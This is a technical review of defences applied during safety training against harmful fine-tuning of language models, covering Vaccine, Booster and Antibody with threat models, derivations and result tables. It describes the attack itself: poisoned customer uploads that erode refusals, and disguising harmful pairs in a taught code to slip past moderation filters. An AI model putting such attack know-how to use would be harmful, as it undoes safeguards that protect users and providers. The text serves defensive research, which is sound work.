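# Alignment-stage defences against harmful fine-tuning that aim to keep models adaptable: Vaccine, Booster and related methods

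## How fine-tuning can undo safety training, and where the defence acts

Harmful fine-tuning is further training of a safety-trained language model on data that contains harmful question-and-answer pairs. It weakens the model's refusals, and can do so even as the model improves at the ordinary task taught by the rest of the data. Alignment-stage defences change the original safety training, aiming to make its effect survive this later training. The best known are Vaccine and Booster, both from a group at the Georgia Institute of Technology. The two papers claim that a provider needs to do the extra computation only once, before any customer fine-tunes the model, and that customers can still adapt the protected model to their own tasks with little loss of accuracy.

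The setting is fine-tuning as a service, which OpenAI and Mistral have both offered. A customer uploads example prompts and answers, and the provider trains its own model on them. The provider keeps the resulting model on its servers, where the customer can query it but not download it. According to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026), a fine-tuned OpenAI model stops working on the day the company retires its base model. The service may also be narrowing. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026), a secondary account, gives January 6 as the end of a window for retraining.

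### The two-stage pipeline

*Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a survey by the group behind Vaccine and Booster, divides the fine-tuning service into two stages. In the alignment stage, the provider trains a pretrained model on alignment data, which are harmful prompts paired with safe answers. The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model on example answers. In the user fine-tuning stage, the provider typically runs SFT again on the customer's examples.

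Both stages train the model through repeated gradient steps. The training loss measures how poorly the model predicts the example answers; it is low when the model gives high probability to each successive piece of the right text. A gradient step is a small change to the weights in the direction that lowers this loss fastest. One step replaces the weights w with w − ηg, where g is the gradient of the loss on a small batch of examples and η is the learning rate.

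Alignment trains the model to refuse harmful prompts, and fine-tuning can undo this if the customer's data pair similar prompts with harmful answers. A step that lowers the loss on those pairs makes the model more likely to comply. The loss no longer includes the alignment data, and nothing in the customer's job penalises this change. The damage can also extend beyond the uploaded prompts. When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model from Meta, on harmful data, its loss also fell on harmful answers it had never seen. With mixed data, a larger share of harmful examples left the model with a higher loss on its original alignment examples.

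*Vaccine* (Huang, Hu and Liu, 2024) attributes this forgetting to embedding drift, the change that fine-tuning causes in the model's hidden embeddings of the alignment data. A hidden embedding is a list of numbers that the model computes internally for a piece of text. The embeddings here are the outputs of the attention layers, which combine information across words. *Booster* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) instead attributes the forgetting to harmful perturbation, a weight update in the direction that lowers the loss on harmful data.

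Most of the experiments save memory with LoRA, which trains small added low-rank matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, LoRA at rank 32 trains about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. In the Vaccine experiments, the researchers merged the LoRA matrices from alignment into the model, then trained a fresh set on the user's data. This second round of training therefore leaves the safety-trained weights unchanged, but the new matrices can still override the safety training.

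### What the attacker controls

Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, who combine Vaccine and Booster in one procedure, state the threat model exactly. The attacker controls the uploaded data and has no hand in the base model or the alignment procedure. The upload U is a mixture,

U = (1 − p)B + pH,

where B is the distribution of ordinary task examples, H the distribution of harmful pairs, and p the harmful fraction. The provider has to settle its alignment procedure without seeing U and without knowing p.

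If a customer uploads 1,000 examples at p = 0.1, 100 are harmful and 900 belong to the ordinary task. In the Booster experiments, the model trains on each example 20 times, in batches of ten. That makes 2,000 gradient steps, with an average of one harmful example per batch.

The provider runs the training, so the attacker cannot raise the learning rate, add more passes over the data or switch the optimiser. In the survey by Huang and colleagues, the provider has full control over alignment, fine-tuning and deployment, but Akram and colleagues describe a defender who controls only the alignment stage. A real provider would choose this restriction to leave the rest of the service unchanged.

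The survey describes some customers who plant harmful data on purpose, so that the provider's own servers produce harmful answers for which the provider may be liable. Others include harmful data by accident because they collect their data carelessly, which is the more common case according to the survey.

The Booster paper's threat model rules out filtering the upload by assuming that harmful and benign examples are inseparable. That is too strong as a description of practice. Huang and colleagues tested one moderation model and found that it missed 7.71% of harmful examples and wrongly flagged 3.64% of harmless ones. Applied to the upload above, it would let through about 8 of the 100 harmful examples and discard about 33 of the 900 others, which reduces p from 10% to roughly 1%. An attacker can get more past a filter by disguising the examples, for instance by first teaching the model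 a code and then uploading the harmful pairs in that code, but the attacker then has to ask the harmful questions in code as well. A test at p = 0.1 or 0.2 is best read as a test of what happens when screening is absent or has largely failed. The Vaccine paper makes a similar point, describing high harmful fractions as less common because ordinary screening can spot them more easily.

An attacker who holds the weights can change the architecture, the loss function and every training setting, and has no need to mix in benign data. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, call this the white-box setting, which arises when a developer releases a model openly or someone steals it. In the black-box setting, the attacker has only a fine-tuning interface that the defender runs. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition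 Numbers*, tested one defence in both settings. In the black-box tests they mixed harmful examples into a user's task. In the white-box tests they used harmful data alone and varied the learning rate from 0.000005 to 0.001 and the number of passes from 5 to 100. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, use separate categories for attackers who poison training data, edit weights, distribute corrupted adapters (small add-on weight files such as LoRA matrices) or work through a provider's interface. The claims made for Vaccine and Booster concern poisoned data uploaded to a provider's service.

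### Scores and datasets

Most of the comparisons use two metrics. The harmful score (HS) is the percentage of a model's answers to unseen harmful prompts that a classifier marks as unsafe, so lower is better. Fine-tune accuracy (FA) is test performance on the user's task after fine-tuning, so higher is better. For an alignment-stage defence, researchers measure both on the same model after alignment and fine-tuning are complete.

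The usual test bed draws heavily on BeaverTails, a public collection of harmful questions with safe and unsafe answers. It supplies the alignment data, the harmful data and the test prompts, and the classifier behind HS comes from the same project. Four datasets stand in for the customer's task:

- SST2, which asks whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative;
- AGNEWS, which asks for the topic of a news item;
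- GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems in words;
- AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions on which GPT-4 rates the answers.

For Booster, Huang and colleagues used 5,000 alignment examples and 5,000 harmful ones, which were drawn from the same distribution as the simulated attack's examples but did not overlap with them. They computed HS on 1,000 prompts, and FA on 872 test items for SST2, 1,000 each for AGNEWS and GSM8K, and 122 for AlpacaEval. Their default attack used n = 1,000 uploaded examples at p = 0.1, with 700 examples for AlpacaEval. The models were Llama2-7B, Qwen2-7B and Gemma2-9B; the Vaccine experiments also included the 2.7-billion-parameter OPT. Test setups have changed little since. Nguyen and colleagues ran their main service experiments on the same three models and on all the tasks except AlpacaEval. These models are small and old by the standards of 2026.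 The Georgia Tech group also starts from versions without prior safety training and aligns them itself on a few thousand pairs, so its results bear most directly on light safety training. A commercial model with a longer alignment process could behave differently.

The Booster paper's figures for plain SFT, with no added defence, show the problem on Llama2-7B with SST2 as the user's task:

| Harmful fraction p | Harmful examples in 1,000 | HS (%) | FA (%) |
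|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.3 | 81.5 |
| 0.05 | 50 | 21.9 | 91.7 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 33.7 | 93.1 |
| 0.15 | 150 | 49.3 | 92.7 |
| 0.2 | 200 | 61.7 | 92.9 |

Including fifty harmful examples in the fine-tuning data raises the share of unsafe answers from almost zero to more than one in five. Task accuracy does not reveal this change. It is lowest for the clean upload, which the paper attributes to the model over-learning refusal and declining harmless questions too. A provider who checked only performance on the customer's task would consider the job at p = 0.2 a success.

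Harmful scores can be compared within a paper but rarely across papers. In the Vaccine paper, plain SFT on the same model and task had a harmful score of 48.6 even with a clean upload, against 1.3 here. The two papers used different versions of the alignment data and different training settings, and either could account for the gap. For plain SFT on SST2 at p = 0.2, Nguyen and colleagues measured 36.3, while the Booster paper reports 61.7.

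### Where a defence can act

The survey by Huang and colleagues sorts defences by when the provider intervenes. An alignment-stage defence changes only the safety training. This group includes Vaccine, Booster, RepNoise, which pushes the model's internal representations of harmful data towards random noise, and TAR, which trains the model against simulated attacks. A fine-tuning-stage defence changes how the provider runs each user's fine-tuning job, for example by keeping the weights close to those of the aligned model, mixing in alignment data, altering the system prompt or filtering the uploaded data. A post-fine-tuning defence repairs the finished model. Antidote, for example, sets the weights it identifies as harmful to zero. Li, Liu and colleagues use nearly the same division but call the stages pre-tuning, during-tuning and post-tuning.

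The main argument for acting early is that it saves computation. A provider aligns a model once and may then use it for a very large number of fine-tuning requests, whereas work at either later stage must be repeated for each request. According to the survey, repeating the safety training after every job would take a lot of computation because the alignment set is typically large, and it may also worsen the model's performance on the customer's task. The drawback of acting early is that the provider has to prepare for data it has not seen, and afterwards makes no use of what the uploaded data could reveal.

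### What counts as success

Rosati and colleagues set out four conditions for calling a model immunized against harmful fine-tuning. According to the Vaccine paper, these conditions guided the work on Vaccine.

Resistance describes how well a defence limits f(t), the model's harmfulness after t steps of training on harmful data. Let φ be the highest level the defender will accept. Strong resistance requires f(t) ≤ φ at every step, however long the attacker trains. Weak resistance allows the model to cross φ eventually, but the defender tries to maximise the number of steps before that happens, ideally beyond what the attacker has the resources to run. HS after a fixed fine-tuning job measures f at only one value of t. It can show that a defence held for 2,000 steps, but not when the model would cross φ.

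Stability requires that the immunized model perform about as well as the original on harmless tasks before any fine-tuning. Generalization requires that the protection hold against harmful data the defender did not use. Rosati and colleagues distinguish new examples of a familiar kind of harm (in-domain) from new kinds of harm (cross-domain). The usual test covers the in-domain case, because the defender's and the attacker's examples both come from BeaverTails.

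Trainability is the requirement that the model stay adaptable. After a similar number of training steps on a harmless dataset, the immunized model should perform about as well as a model without the defence. FA after a fixed number of passes measures this directly, provided it is compared with the FA of an undefended model trained in the same way. The Georgia Tech group's survey uses "stability" for performance on the user's task after fine-tuning, which Rosati and colleagues call trainability.

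Rosati and colleagues recommend testing trainability on tasks that a model does badly before training. Judged by scores alone, the standard tasks meet this criterion. In the Vaccine experiments, user fine-tuning raised the aligned model's score from 17.6% to 93.8% on SST2 and from 2.2% to 20.2% on GSM8K. But SST2 has only two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%. The initial 17.6% suggests that the model was failing to reply in the required form, so part of what it learned was probably the format.

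Rosati and colleagues list trainability as optional, since a model that nobody can fine-tune is still safe from harmful fine-tuning. They still value it because many people fine-tune models for legitimate purposes and would have a reason to remove a defence that stopped them. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, include adaptability to benign tasks in their definition of immunization, but find that the protection weakens when the attacker's setup changes. A company that sells fine-tuning needs trainability, and this makes the problem difficult. Harmful and harmless learning happen through the same gradient steps, so a defence that slowed all learning would protect the model but ruin the service. At p = 0.1, the model has to learn from nine examples in the average batch and resist the tenth, without a label to identify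 it.

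## The case for making hidden embeddings robust: Vaccine

Vaccine trains the model during alignment to give safe answers even when its hidden embeddings are slightly altered. It uses only the alignment data, without harmful answers or examples of the customer's task. Huang and colleagues argue that harmful fine-tuning causes embedding drift, in which the embeddings shift so far that they no longer carry the right information about the prompt. If they are right, a model trained to answer safely under such shifts should still do so after a customer fine-tunes it.

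### Embedding drift

To measure drift, Huang and colleagues ran the same alignment examples through a model before and after user fine-tuning and took the L2 norm (straight-line length) of the difference between the embeddings. In Llama2-7B models aligned with SFT, both drift and the loss on the alignment data grew with the harmful fraction of the user's data. Within a single fine-tuning run, drift began to climb first, at about step 1,000, and the alignment loss followed at about step 1,500.

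If a layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W, its output is Wx. Fine-tuning changes the matrix by ΔW, so the output becomes Wx + ΔWx, and the second term is the drift. Any update causes drift, even one from fine-tuning only on film reviews, so drift is not damaging in itself. For the hypothesis to hold, harmful data must cause more drift than ordinary data, or a worse kind.

The Vaccine paper is inconsistent about how much its measurements prove, calling drift a probable cause in the abstract, a conjecture in the analysis and "the cause" in its list of contributions. The evidence is a correlation across values of p and the order of events in time, and both would look the same if harmful training changed the embeddings and the refusals separately. Another reason for caution is that drift also rose with p, though less steeply, when Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama2-7B that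 had received no safety training. That model's loss on the alignment data was high throughout. It had no alignment to forget, so its drift can only have come from learning the new data.

Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Anchor*, tested the hypothesis by limiting drift during an attack. They trained Llama3.1-8B on harmful examples and penalised the L2 distance, at every layer, between its internal representations and those of the safe model it started from. Between steps 120 and 480 the drift stayed at about 35, yet the harmful score rose from 12 to 59, so a model can become harmful with little drift. Training on SST2, a harmless task, without a penalty produced more drift than the attack did.

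This is strong evidence against using the size of drift to gauge safety, but weaker evidence against Vaccine itself. Lu and colleagues, who propose a rival defence, describe Vaccine as a method that inhibits drift, but its training objective rewards tolerance of drift, including small shifts in damaging directions. They also do not state which prompts they used to measure the distance, whereas the Vaccine paper measures it on the alignment data.

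The direction of the change may matter more than its size. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) found that a direction in the model's hidden states associated with refusal shifts during fine-tuning, most sharply at the start. Limiting how far hidden states moved along this direction typically reduced both the shift and the loss of safety, and the paper treats the shift as one key factor among others. *RefusalGuard* (2026) describes three ways fine-tuning could weaken refusal, which a single L2 distance cannot distinguish: harmful prompts may activate the refusal-related region less strongly, the region may rotate, or the activations may collapse towards a few unstable directions.

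### Training against the worst shift

Suppose a model has K layers, and let e_k be the output of layer k. During alignment, Vaccine adds a vector ε_k to each of these outputs:

ẽ_k = f_k(ẽ_(k−1)) + ε_k,

where f_k is the ordinary computation of layer k. Let ε be all the vectors ε_1 to ε_K joined end to end. Training then solves a min-max problem over the N alignment examples:

min over w, max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ, of (1/N) Σ L(x_i, y_i; w, ε).

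Here x_i is a harmful prompt, y_i its safe answer, w the weights, L the loss, and ρ a limit on the total length of the shift. The inner maximisation looks for the shift that most increases the loss on the safe answers. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights to keep the loss low even under that shift.

An exact search for the worst shift at every training step would take too much computation, so Huang and colleagues approximate it. Let g_k be the gradient of the loss with respect to e_k, which describes how the loss responds when that layer's output moves slightly. For small shifts, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

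L(ε) ≈ L(0) + ε_1·g_1 + … + ε_K·g_K.

The term L(0) does not depend on ε, so only the sum matters. With g as the joined gradient of all the layers, the sum is ε·g, and it can be no larger than ‖ε‖‖g‖, which is at most ρ‖g‖. It reaches that ceiling when ε points in the same direction as g and has length ρ. The worst shift for layer k is therefore

ε_k* = ρ g_k / ‖g‖.

The divisor is the norm of all the layers' gradients together, so the layers share one limit.

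In an example model with two layers and two numbers in each embedding, the gradients are (3, 0) for the first layer and (0, 4) for the second, and ρ = 2. The joined gradient has length √(9 + 16) = 5. The perturbations are 2 × (3, 0)/5 = (1.2, 0) and 2 × (0, 4)/5 = (0, 1.6), and their joint length is √(1.44 + 2.56) = 2, which is the limit. The predicted increase in the loss is 1.2 × 3 + 1.6 × 4 = 10, which equals ρ‖g‖. The predicted increase would be 8 if a shift of length 2 were applied to the second layer alone, and 6 if it were applied to the first layer alone. The formula shifts the second layer more because the loss is more sensitive to it, but it also shifts the first.

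The formula divides by ‖g‖, so the shift has length ρ at every step, however small the gradients become. Huang and colleagues trained until the alignment loss was close to zero. At that point ordinary SFT has little left to correct, but Vaccine still shifts the embeddings by ρ on every batch, and the loss on the shifted batch may be well above zero.

### The two passes

Each step of alignment proceeds as follows:

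1. Draw a batch of alignment examples.
2. Run the model forward on the batch, then backward to obtain g_k for every layer. Leave the weights as they are.
3. Compute ε_k for every layer from the formula above.
4. Run the same batch forward again, adding ε_k to the output of layer k, and compute the loss on the safe answers.
5. Run backward through this disturbed computation to obtain the gradient for the weights, and let the optimiser make an ordinary update with it.

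The next step uses a new batch and new perturbations. The finished model contains no perturbations, and the customer's fine-tuning job is plain SFT. The second pass roughly doubles alignment time. *Targeted Vaccine* (2024), a follow-up, perturbs only selected layers to save memory.

In the main experiments, Huang and colleagues aligned each model on 2,000 harmful prompts paired with safe answers, in batches of five for 50 passes over the data, or 20,000 steps. Their learning rate for user fine-tuning was a hundred times smaller than for alignment. They explain that a higher rate made the attack stronger without improving accuracy on the user's task. Since the provider sets this rate, choosing a low one fits the threat model.

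The separate LoRA adapters for alignment and user training matter. Huang and colleagues compared this design with one in which user training continues on the alignment adapter. On SST2, Vaccine had a harmful score of 55.2 with one adapter and 48.9 with two, while plain SFT scored 58.2 and 55.7. Vaccine with one adapter was hardly better than plain SFT with two. A plausible reason is that a single adapter lets user training overwrite the weights that hold the safety training. On GSM8K, however, Vaccine's results went slightly the other way, at 68.4 with one adapter and 69.4 with two.

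### From tolerance to safety

For any prompt, a fine-tuned model computes what the original model would with some shift added at each layer. If the combined norm of those shifts were at most ρ, and alignment had made the loss small even for the worst shifts of that size, then the loss on the alignment data would stay small after the attack. This is the best formal reason to expect Vaccine to work.

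Vaccine offers no guarantee, because the provider chooses ρ before seeing any upload and the real shifts may exceed it. The one-step formula also only approximates the worst shift, and it becomes less accurate as ρ grows. Moreover, a low loss on the alignment prompts does not ensure safe answers to new ones. When Huang and colleagues raised ρ from 0.01 to 1, the alignment loss at the end of the attack fell from 0.0437 to 0.0075, but the harmful score was 54.4 in both cases. At ρ = 2, the harmful score dropped to 49.0, although the alignment loss was only slightly lower, at 0.0065. The harmful score evidently depends on more than how well the model retains the alignment examples.

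The paper also describes its aim as "invariant" embeddings, meaning embeddings that fine-tuning moves less. The objective penalises a high loss when the embeddings are shifted, but it has no term for how far later training will move them. Vaccine models' embeddings still drifted less than those of SFT models under the same attack. In two-dimensional plots, the embeddings of both kinds of model moved in a particular direction at high p, but Vaccine's moved less. Huang and colleagues attribute the smaller drift to the perturbed training but do not derive it.

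### Kinship with other adversarial methods

The two-pass scheme closely resembles sharpness-aware minimization, a general training method from 2020. That method uses one normalised gradient step to find the small change to the weights that most raises the loss, then updates the model using the gradient at the changed weights. Vaccine does the same but perturbs hidden embeddings instead of weights. The older fast gradient sign method also uses one gradient-based step, but to perturb a model's input.

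Latent adversarial training is closer still. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, applied almost the same min-max objective to a model's internal activations to remove trojans, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, and to protect against kinds of attack the developer had not foreseen. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, developed a targeted version that steers the activations towards a specific harmful answer. Both groups computed the perturbation by projected gradient descent, which takes several gradient steps and brings the result back within the size limit whenever it exceeds it.

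| | Vaccine | Casper and colleagues | Sheshadri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of the perturbation | Raises the loss on the safe answer | Raises the loss on the desired answer | Lowers the loss on a harmful answer |
| Layers perturbed in Llama2-7B | All | One (layer 4 of 32) | Four (8, 16, 24 and 30) |
| Size limit | Shared by all layers | For the one layer | Separate for each layer |
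| Gradient steps per perturbation | One | Several | Several |
| Main use | Before harmful fine-tuning | After harmful or trojaned training | Against jailbreaks and backdoors, and for unlearning |

Because Vaccine takes a single step, it depends on the loss being nearly linear over a distance ρ. If the loss is curved over that distance, several steps can find a more damaging shift, but they require more computation. Sheshadri and colleagues' jailbreak defence, which also perturbed the input embeddings, needed nine times as many passes as plain refusal training, compared with twice as many for Vaccine. Huang and colleagues leave open whether the more damaging shift justifies the extra computation.

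The choice of target may matter as much as the number of steps. Vaccine trains the model to withstand any shift that spoils the safe answer, including one that would make it produce gibberish, whereas harmful fine-tuning pushes the model towards fluent compliance. Sheshadri and colleagues found that untargeted perturbations did about as well as targeted ones against some jailbreaks and much worse against others. They tested adversarial prompts, so their result only suggests that the same may be true of fine-tuning attacks. Casper and colleagues found their method less predictable than ordinary adversarial training and sensitive to the choice of layer, and they had no principled way to set the perturbation's size. Vaccine avoids the choice of layer by perturbing all of them, but the provider still has to find the perturbation size ρ by trial and error.

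### Main results

The headline comparison uses Llama2-7B with SST2 as the customer's task, 1,000 uploaded examples and p = 0.1. Vaccine had a harmful score of 48.2 against 55.2 for SFT, and a fine-tune accuracy of 93.8 against 94.4. Huang and colleagues computed both scores on 500 test items, so the difference is 35 fewer unsafe answers and three fewer correct labels. They ran the same comparison at other harmful fractions:

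| Harmful fraction p | SFT: HS | Vaccine: HS | SFT: FA | Vaccine: FA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.6 | 42.4 | 94.2 | 92.6 |
| 0.01 | 49.8 | 42.2 | 94.4 | 92.6 |
| 0.05 | 52.6 | 42.8 | 94.8 | 93.0 |
| 0.1 | 55.2 | 48.2 | 94.4 | 93.8 |
| 0.2 | 60.0 | 56.6 | 94.2 | 95.0 |

The case for Vaccine is strongest at low harmful fractions. Fifty harmful examples in the upload raised its harmful score by only 0.4 points over the clean upload, while SFT's rose by 4.0. At p = 0.2 this advantage was gone, with Vaccine's score 14.2 points above its clean value and SFT's 11.4 above. Vaccine was still the safer model because it had started lower. At p = 0.1 the two methods were 7.0 points apart, but 6.2 of those points were already present with a clean upload. Much of the benefit in the headline figure therefore seems to come from a safer model after alignment or harmless fine-tuning, and less of it from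 resistance to the harmful examples.

Huang and colleagues also compared Vaccine with methods that act during user fine-tuning. VLGuard, which mixes alignment data into the customer's fine-tuning data, had a harmful score of 54.4 at p = 0.1 and slightly better accuracy than Vaccine. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to weights that were important for alignment, had a harmful score of 50.6 but cut accuracy to 86.8. Vaccine had the lowest harmful score of the group at p = 0.1, and it requires no extra work for each customer. At p = 0.2, VLGuard and EWC both had lower harmful scores than Vaccine.

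All these harmful scores are high, partly because alignment on full-sentence answers taught the models to respond coherently, and some of those responses were unsafe. Vaccine's aligned model scored 43.8 before any customer data arrived, meaning it gave unsafe answers to more than two in five harmful prompts. Llama2-7B with no safety training, fine-tuned on clean SST2 data, scored only 34.2, lower than either aligned model, because it had learned to reply in single words. When asked how to make counterfeit money, it answered "counterfeit", which the classifier marked harmless. The classifier can also make Vaccine look safer than it is. When asked how to play Russian roulette, the Vaccine model advised downloading the game from its developer's website. This counted as harmless, although the model had misunderstood the question rather than refused to answer it.

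On other customer tasks, the published results for Llama2-7B are:

| Customer's task | SFT: HS | Vaccine: HS | SFT: FA | Vaccine: FA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 52.8 | 42.8 | 94.8 | 93.0 |
| AGNEWS | 52.6 | 41.6 | 89.2 | 89.2 |
| GSM8K | 68.4 | 65.0 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
| AlpacaEval | 67.8 | 54.0 | 43.14 | 44.23 |

The paper labels these as results under its default setting of p = 0.1, but the SST2 row matches its results for p = 0.05. The p = 0.1 figures for three of the tasks seem to be in the comparison of adapter designs. There, Vaccine's harmful score was lower than SFT's by 6.8 points on SST2, 5.6 on AGNEWS and 8.2 on GSM8K. Its accuracy was also lower, by 0.8, 0.2 and 3.0 points respectively.

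Protection was weakest in the table on GSM8K, which was also by far the longest fine-tuning job. Huang and colleagues used 4,000 or 5,000 examples (the paper gives both figures) and 50 passes over the data, for at least ten times as many gradient steps as on SST2. Larger uploads had a similar effect on SST2, where going from 500 to 2,500 examples with p fixed at 0.05 raised Vaccine's harmful score from 41.4 to 55.4 and SFT's from 49.6 to 61.4. Vaccine's score was still about six points lower than SFT's, but its safety declined as the attack got longer, which is at most weak resistance in the terms of Rosati and colleagues.

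Vaccine also helped on models other than Llama2-7B. On SST2, under the same settings as the four-task table, it lowered the harmful score by 5.6 points on OPT-2.7B and by 6.4 on Vicuna-7B, a chat model derived from Llama. When Lu and colleagues retested it on Llama3.1-8B with SST2 and p = 0.1, it lowered the harmful score by 6.4 points, from 67.8 with SFT to 61.4. Accuracy fell from 94.61 to 92.55, a larger loss than in the original headline result.

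Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they built Vaccine only on supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They lacked the computing resources to try reinforcement learning from human feedback, which commercial providers commonly use for alignment. That method trains a model on ratings of its answers and keeps several models in memory at once. They also say that their customer tasks are not the main uses of language models, and name conversation and software agents as better tests. They suggest, but did not test, adding a matching defence at the fine-tuning stage. Harmful examples may have to disturb a Vaccine-trained model in unusual ways to overcome its training, so a provider that tracked loss or embedding drift for each example might be able to identify them.

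## The case for making harmful updates less effective: Booster

Booster trains a model so that a gradient step on harmful data lowers its loss on harmful answers as little as possible. Unlike Vaccine, which prepares the model for altered embeddings, Booster simulates a step of the attack itself during alignment, so the provider needs harmful data as well as alignment data. Huang and colleagues argue that steps on harmful data lower the loss on harmful answers, and that the model starts to comply with harmful prompts as this loss falls. If such steps lower the loss only slightly after alignment, the same poisoned upload should do less damage.

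### Harmful and harmless training steps

Huang and colleagues tested the first part of this argument by fine-tuning an aligned Llama2-7B separately on SST2 and on harmful data. With harmful data, the harmful score rose substantially as training went on, and the harmful loss fell steeply, even on unseen examples. With SST2, the harmful score hardly changed and the harmful loss rose slightly.

Huang and colleagues call the harmful perturbation the root cause of broken alignment. This is a weaker claim than it sounds, because a harmful perturbation is by definition one step of the attack. The experiment shows that harmful training makes a model harmful and that training on film reviews does not. Unlike the embedding-drift hypothesis, the claim does not explain what changes inside the model. This is an advantage for Booster as a defence, because it does not rely on a disputed internal mechanism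 and so is unaffected by the evidence Lu and colleagues found against drift. It does assume that the simulated steps resemble the attacker's and that weakening a single step also weakens a run of thousands.

SST2 is also only one narrow task. Akram and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on a harmless task also weakened safety. Booster simulates only harmful steps. Harmless training on SST2 raised the harmful loss slightly, and Huang and colleagues suggest, as future work, that alignment could try to amplify that rise so that the ordinary examples in an upload would offset the harmful ones.

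### The objective

Let f(w) be the loss on the alignment data and h(w) the loss on the harmful data, for a model with weights w. Let g be the gradient of h at w. Booster solves

min over w of f(w) + λ[h(w) − h(w − αg/‖g‖)].

The first term is the alignment loss from ordinary safety training. In the brackets, w − αg/‖g‖ is the model after one simulated harmful step of length α, so the bracketed difference is how much that step lowers the harmful loss. The constant λ sets the weight of this reduction relative to the alignment loss.

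A Taylor expansion shows what the gap measures when α is small. To first order,

h(w − αg/‖g‖) ≈ h(w) − α(g·g)/‖g‖ = h(w) − α‖g‖,

so the gap is approximately α‖g‖. The added term is therefore close to λα times the norm of the harmful gradient. It is large where the harmful loss slopes steeply and near zero where the slope is flat. Huang and colleagues note that earlier work had penalised a gradient norm in a similar way, to help models generalise.

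*Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026), a separate defence, derives the same term from the idea of flatness. It defines the sharpness of the harmful loss as h(w) minus the lowest value of h within a distance ρ of w, and estimates that lowest value with one normalised gradient step. This is Booster's gap with ρ in place of α. Sharpness-aware minimization uses a similar step, but to raise the ordinary training loss instead of lowering the harmful loss.

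Antibody's version adjusts λ at every step, adding just enough of the flatness gradient to guarantee a set reduction in sharpness. With a constant λ, the update is the same as Booster's. The adjusted term alone did not improve on Booster. With GSM8K as the user's task and a harmful fraction of 0.2, a model aligned with only that term had a harmful score of 13.0, against 9.1 for Booster and 23.9 for SFT. Antibody's much lower final score depends on further components, including a change to user fine-tuning.

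### Three passes per step

To train on this objective, the provider needs the gradient of the gap. Let u = g/‖g‖ be the direction of the simulated step, w′ = w − αu the weights after it, and g′ the gradient of h at w′. The exact gradient of the gap is

g − g′ + αJᵀg′,

where J describes how the direction u changes as w changes. Computing J requires the second derivatives of the harmful loss, which is very expensive for a large model. Huang and colleagues treat the direction as fixed and keep only g − g′.

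The omitted part is smaller than it looks. Because u always has length 1, a small change in w can only turn it sideways, at right angles to itself. The gradient g′ points almost along u and has a sideways part of order α. Only this sideways part survives the multiplication by Jᵀ, and the α in front makes the omitted term of order α². With H as the matrix of second derivatives, the kept and omitted parts are, to leading order,

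g − g′ ≈ αHu and αJᵀg′ ≈ −(α²/‖g‖)H(I − uuᵀ)Hu.

The kept part is the gradient of a penalty α‖g‖, since the gradient of ‖g‖ is Hu. But the omitted part has ‖g‖ in its denominator, so the approximation becomes less accurate as training shrinks the harmful gradient.

For example, a model might have a single weight w = 1, harmful loss h(w) = 2w² and step size α = 0.1. The gradient is 4w = 4, so the normalised direction is 1 and the simulated step gives w′ = 0.9. The harmful loss falls from 2 to 2 × 0.81 = 1.62, a drop of 0.38. The first-order estimate of this drop, α‖g‖, is 0.4, and the 0.02 difference is the second-order correction. The gradient at w′ is 3.6, so the added gradient, before multiplication by λ, is 4 − 3.6 = 0.4. Treating the normalised direction as constant introduces no error in this gradient, because with one weight a small change in w does not change the direction.

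Each alignment step runs as follows:

1. Draw a batch of alignment data and a batch of harmful data.
2. Compute the gradient of f on the alignment batch.
3. Compute the gradient g of h on the harmful batch.
4. Move the weights temporarily to w − αg/‖g‖ and compute the gradient g′ on the same harmful batch.
5. Return to the original weights and update them with ∇f + λ(g − g′).

Huang and colleagues set λ = 5 and α = 0.1 and trained for 20 passes over 5,000 alignment examples in batches of ten, or 10,000 steps. Computing three gradients roughly triples alignment time. The customer's fine-tuning job is plain SFT, as with Vaccine.

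Subtracting g moves the weights in the direction that lowers the harmful loss, just as the attack would, while adding g′ moves them in the direction that raises it, as measured from the shifted position. If the slope of the harmful loss were constant, the two would cancel exactly. The remainder depends on how the slope changes over the distance α, and it steers the model towards weights where the harmful loss is flatter.

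In the one-weight example, the harmful loss is flatter towards w = 0, where it is also lowest. The gap is small there too, because once a model has fully learned the harmful data, another step cannot reduce the loss further. Booster's added term therefore does not by itself distinguish a safe model from a thoroughly harmful one, and safety has to come from the alignment loss f. This is consistent with the failure of the defence at very large λ, with a harmful score of 77.2 at λ = 100, although Huang and colleagues offer only the related explanation that the alignment loss is then hard to minimise.

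The simulated step is also short compared with a real attack. Akram and colleagues applied LoRA matrices of rank 32 to the query, key and value matrices of every layer in Llama2-7B, which gives about 25 million trainable numbers. During user fine-tuning, the AdamW optimiser typically changes each number by no more than about the learning rate, here 0.00001, so one step has a length of at most about 0.05. If Booster's adapters are of similar size, the simulated step is about as long as two full-sized steps of an attack that takes 2,000. Nothing in the objective requires the harmful loss to stay flat beyond that distance, so whether it does has to be tested experimentally.

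### Why ordinary learning can continue

Booster penalises the gradient on harmful examples and leaves the gradient on ordinary ones alone. This is the main reason to expect customers to be able to adapt the model. After a small plain gradient step on training example i, the loss on another example o changes by about

−η ∇ℓ_o·∇ℓ_i,

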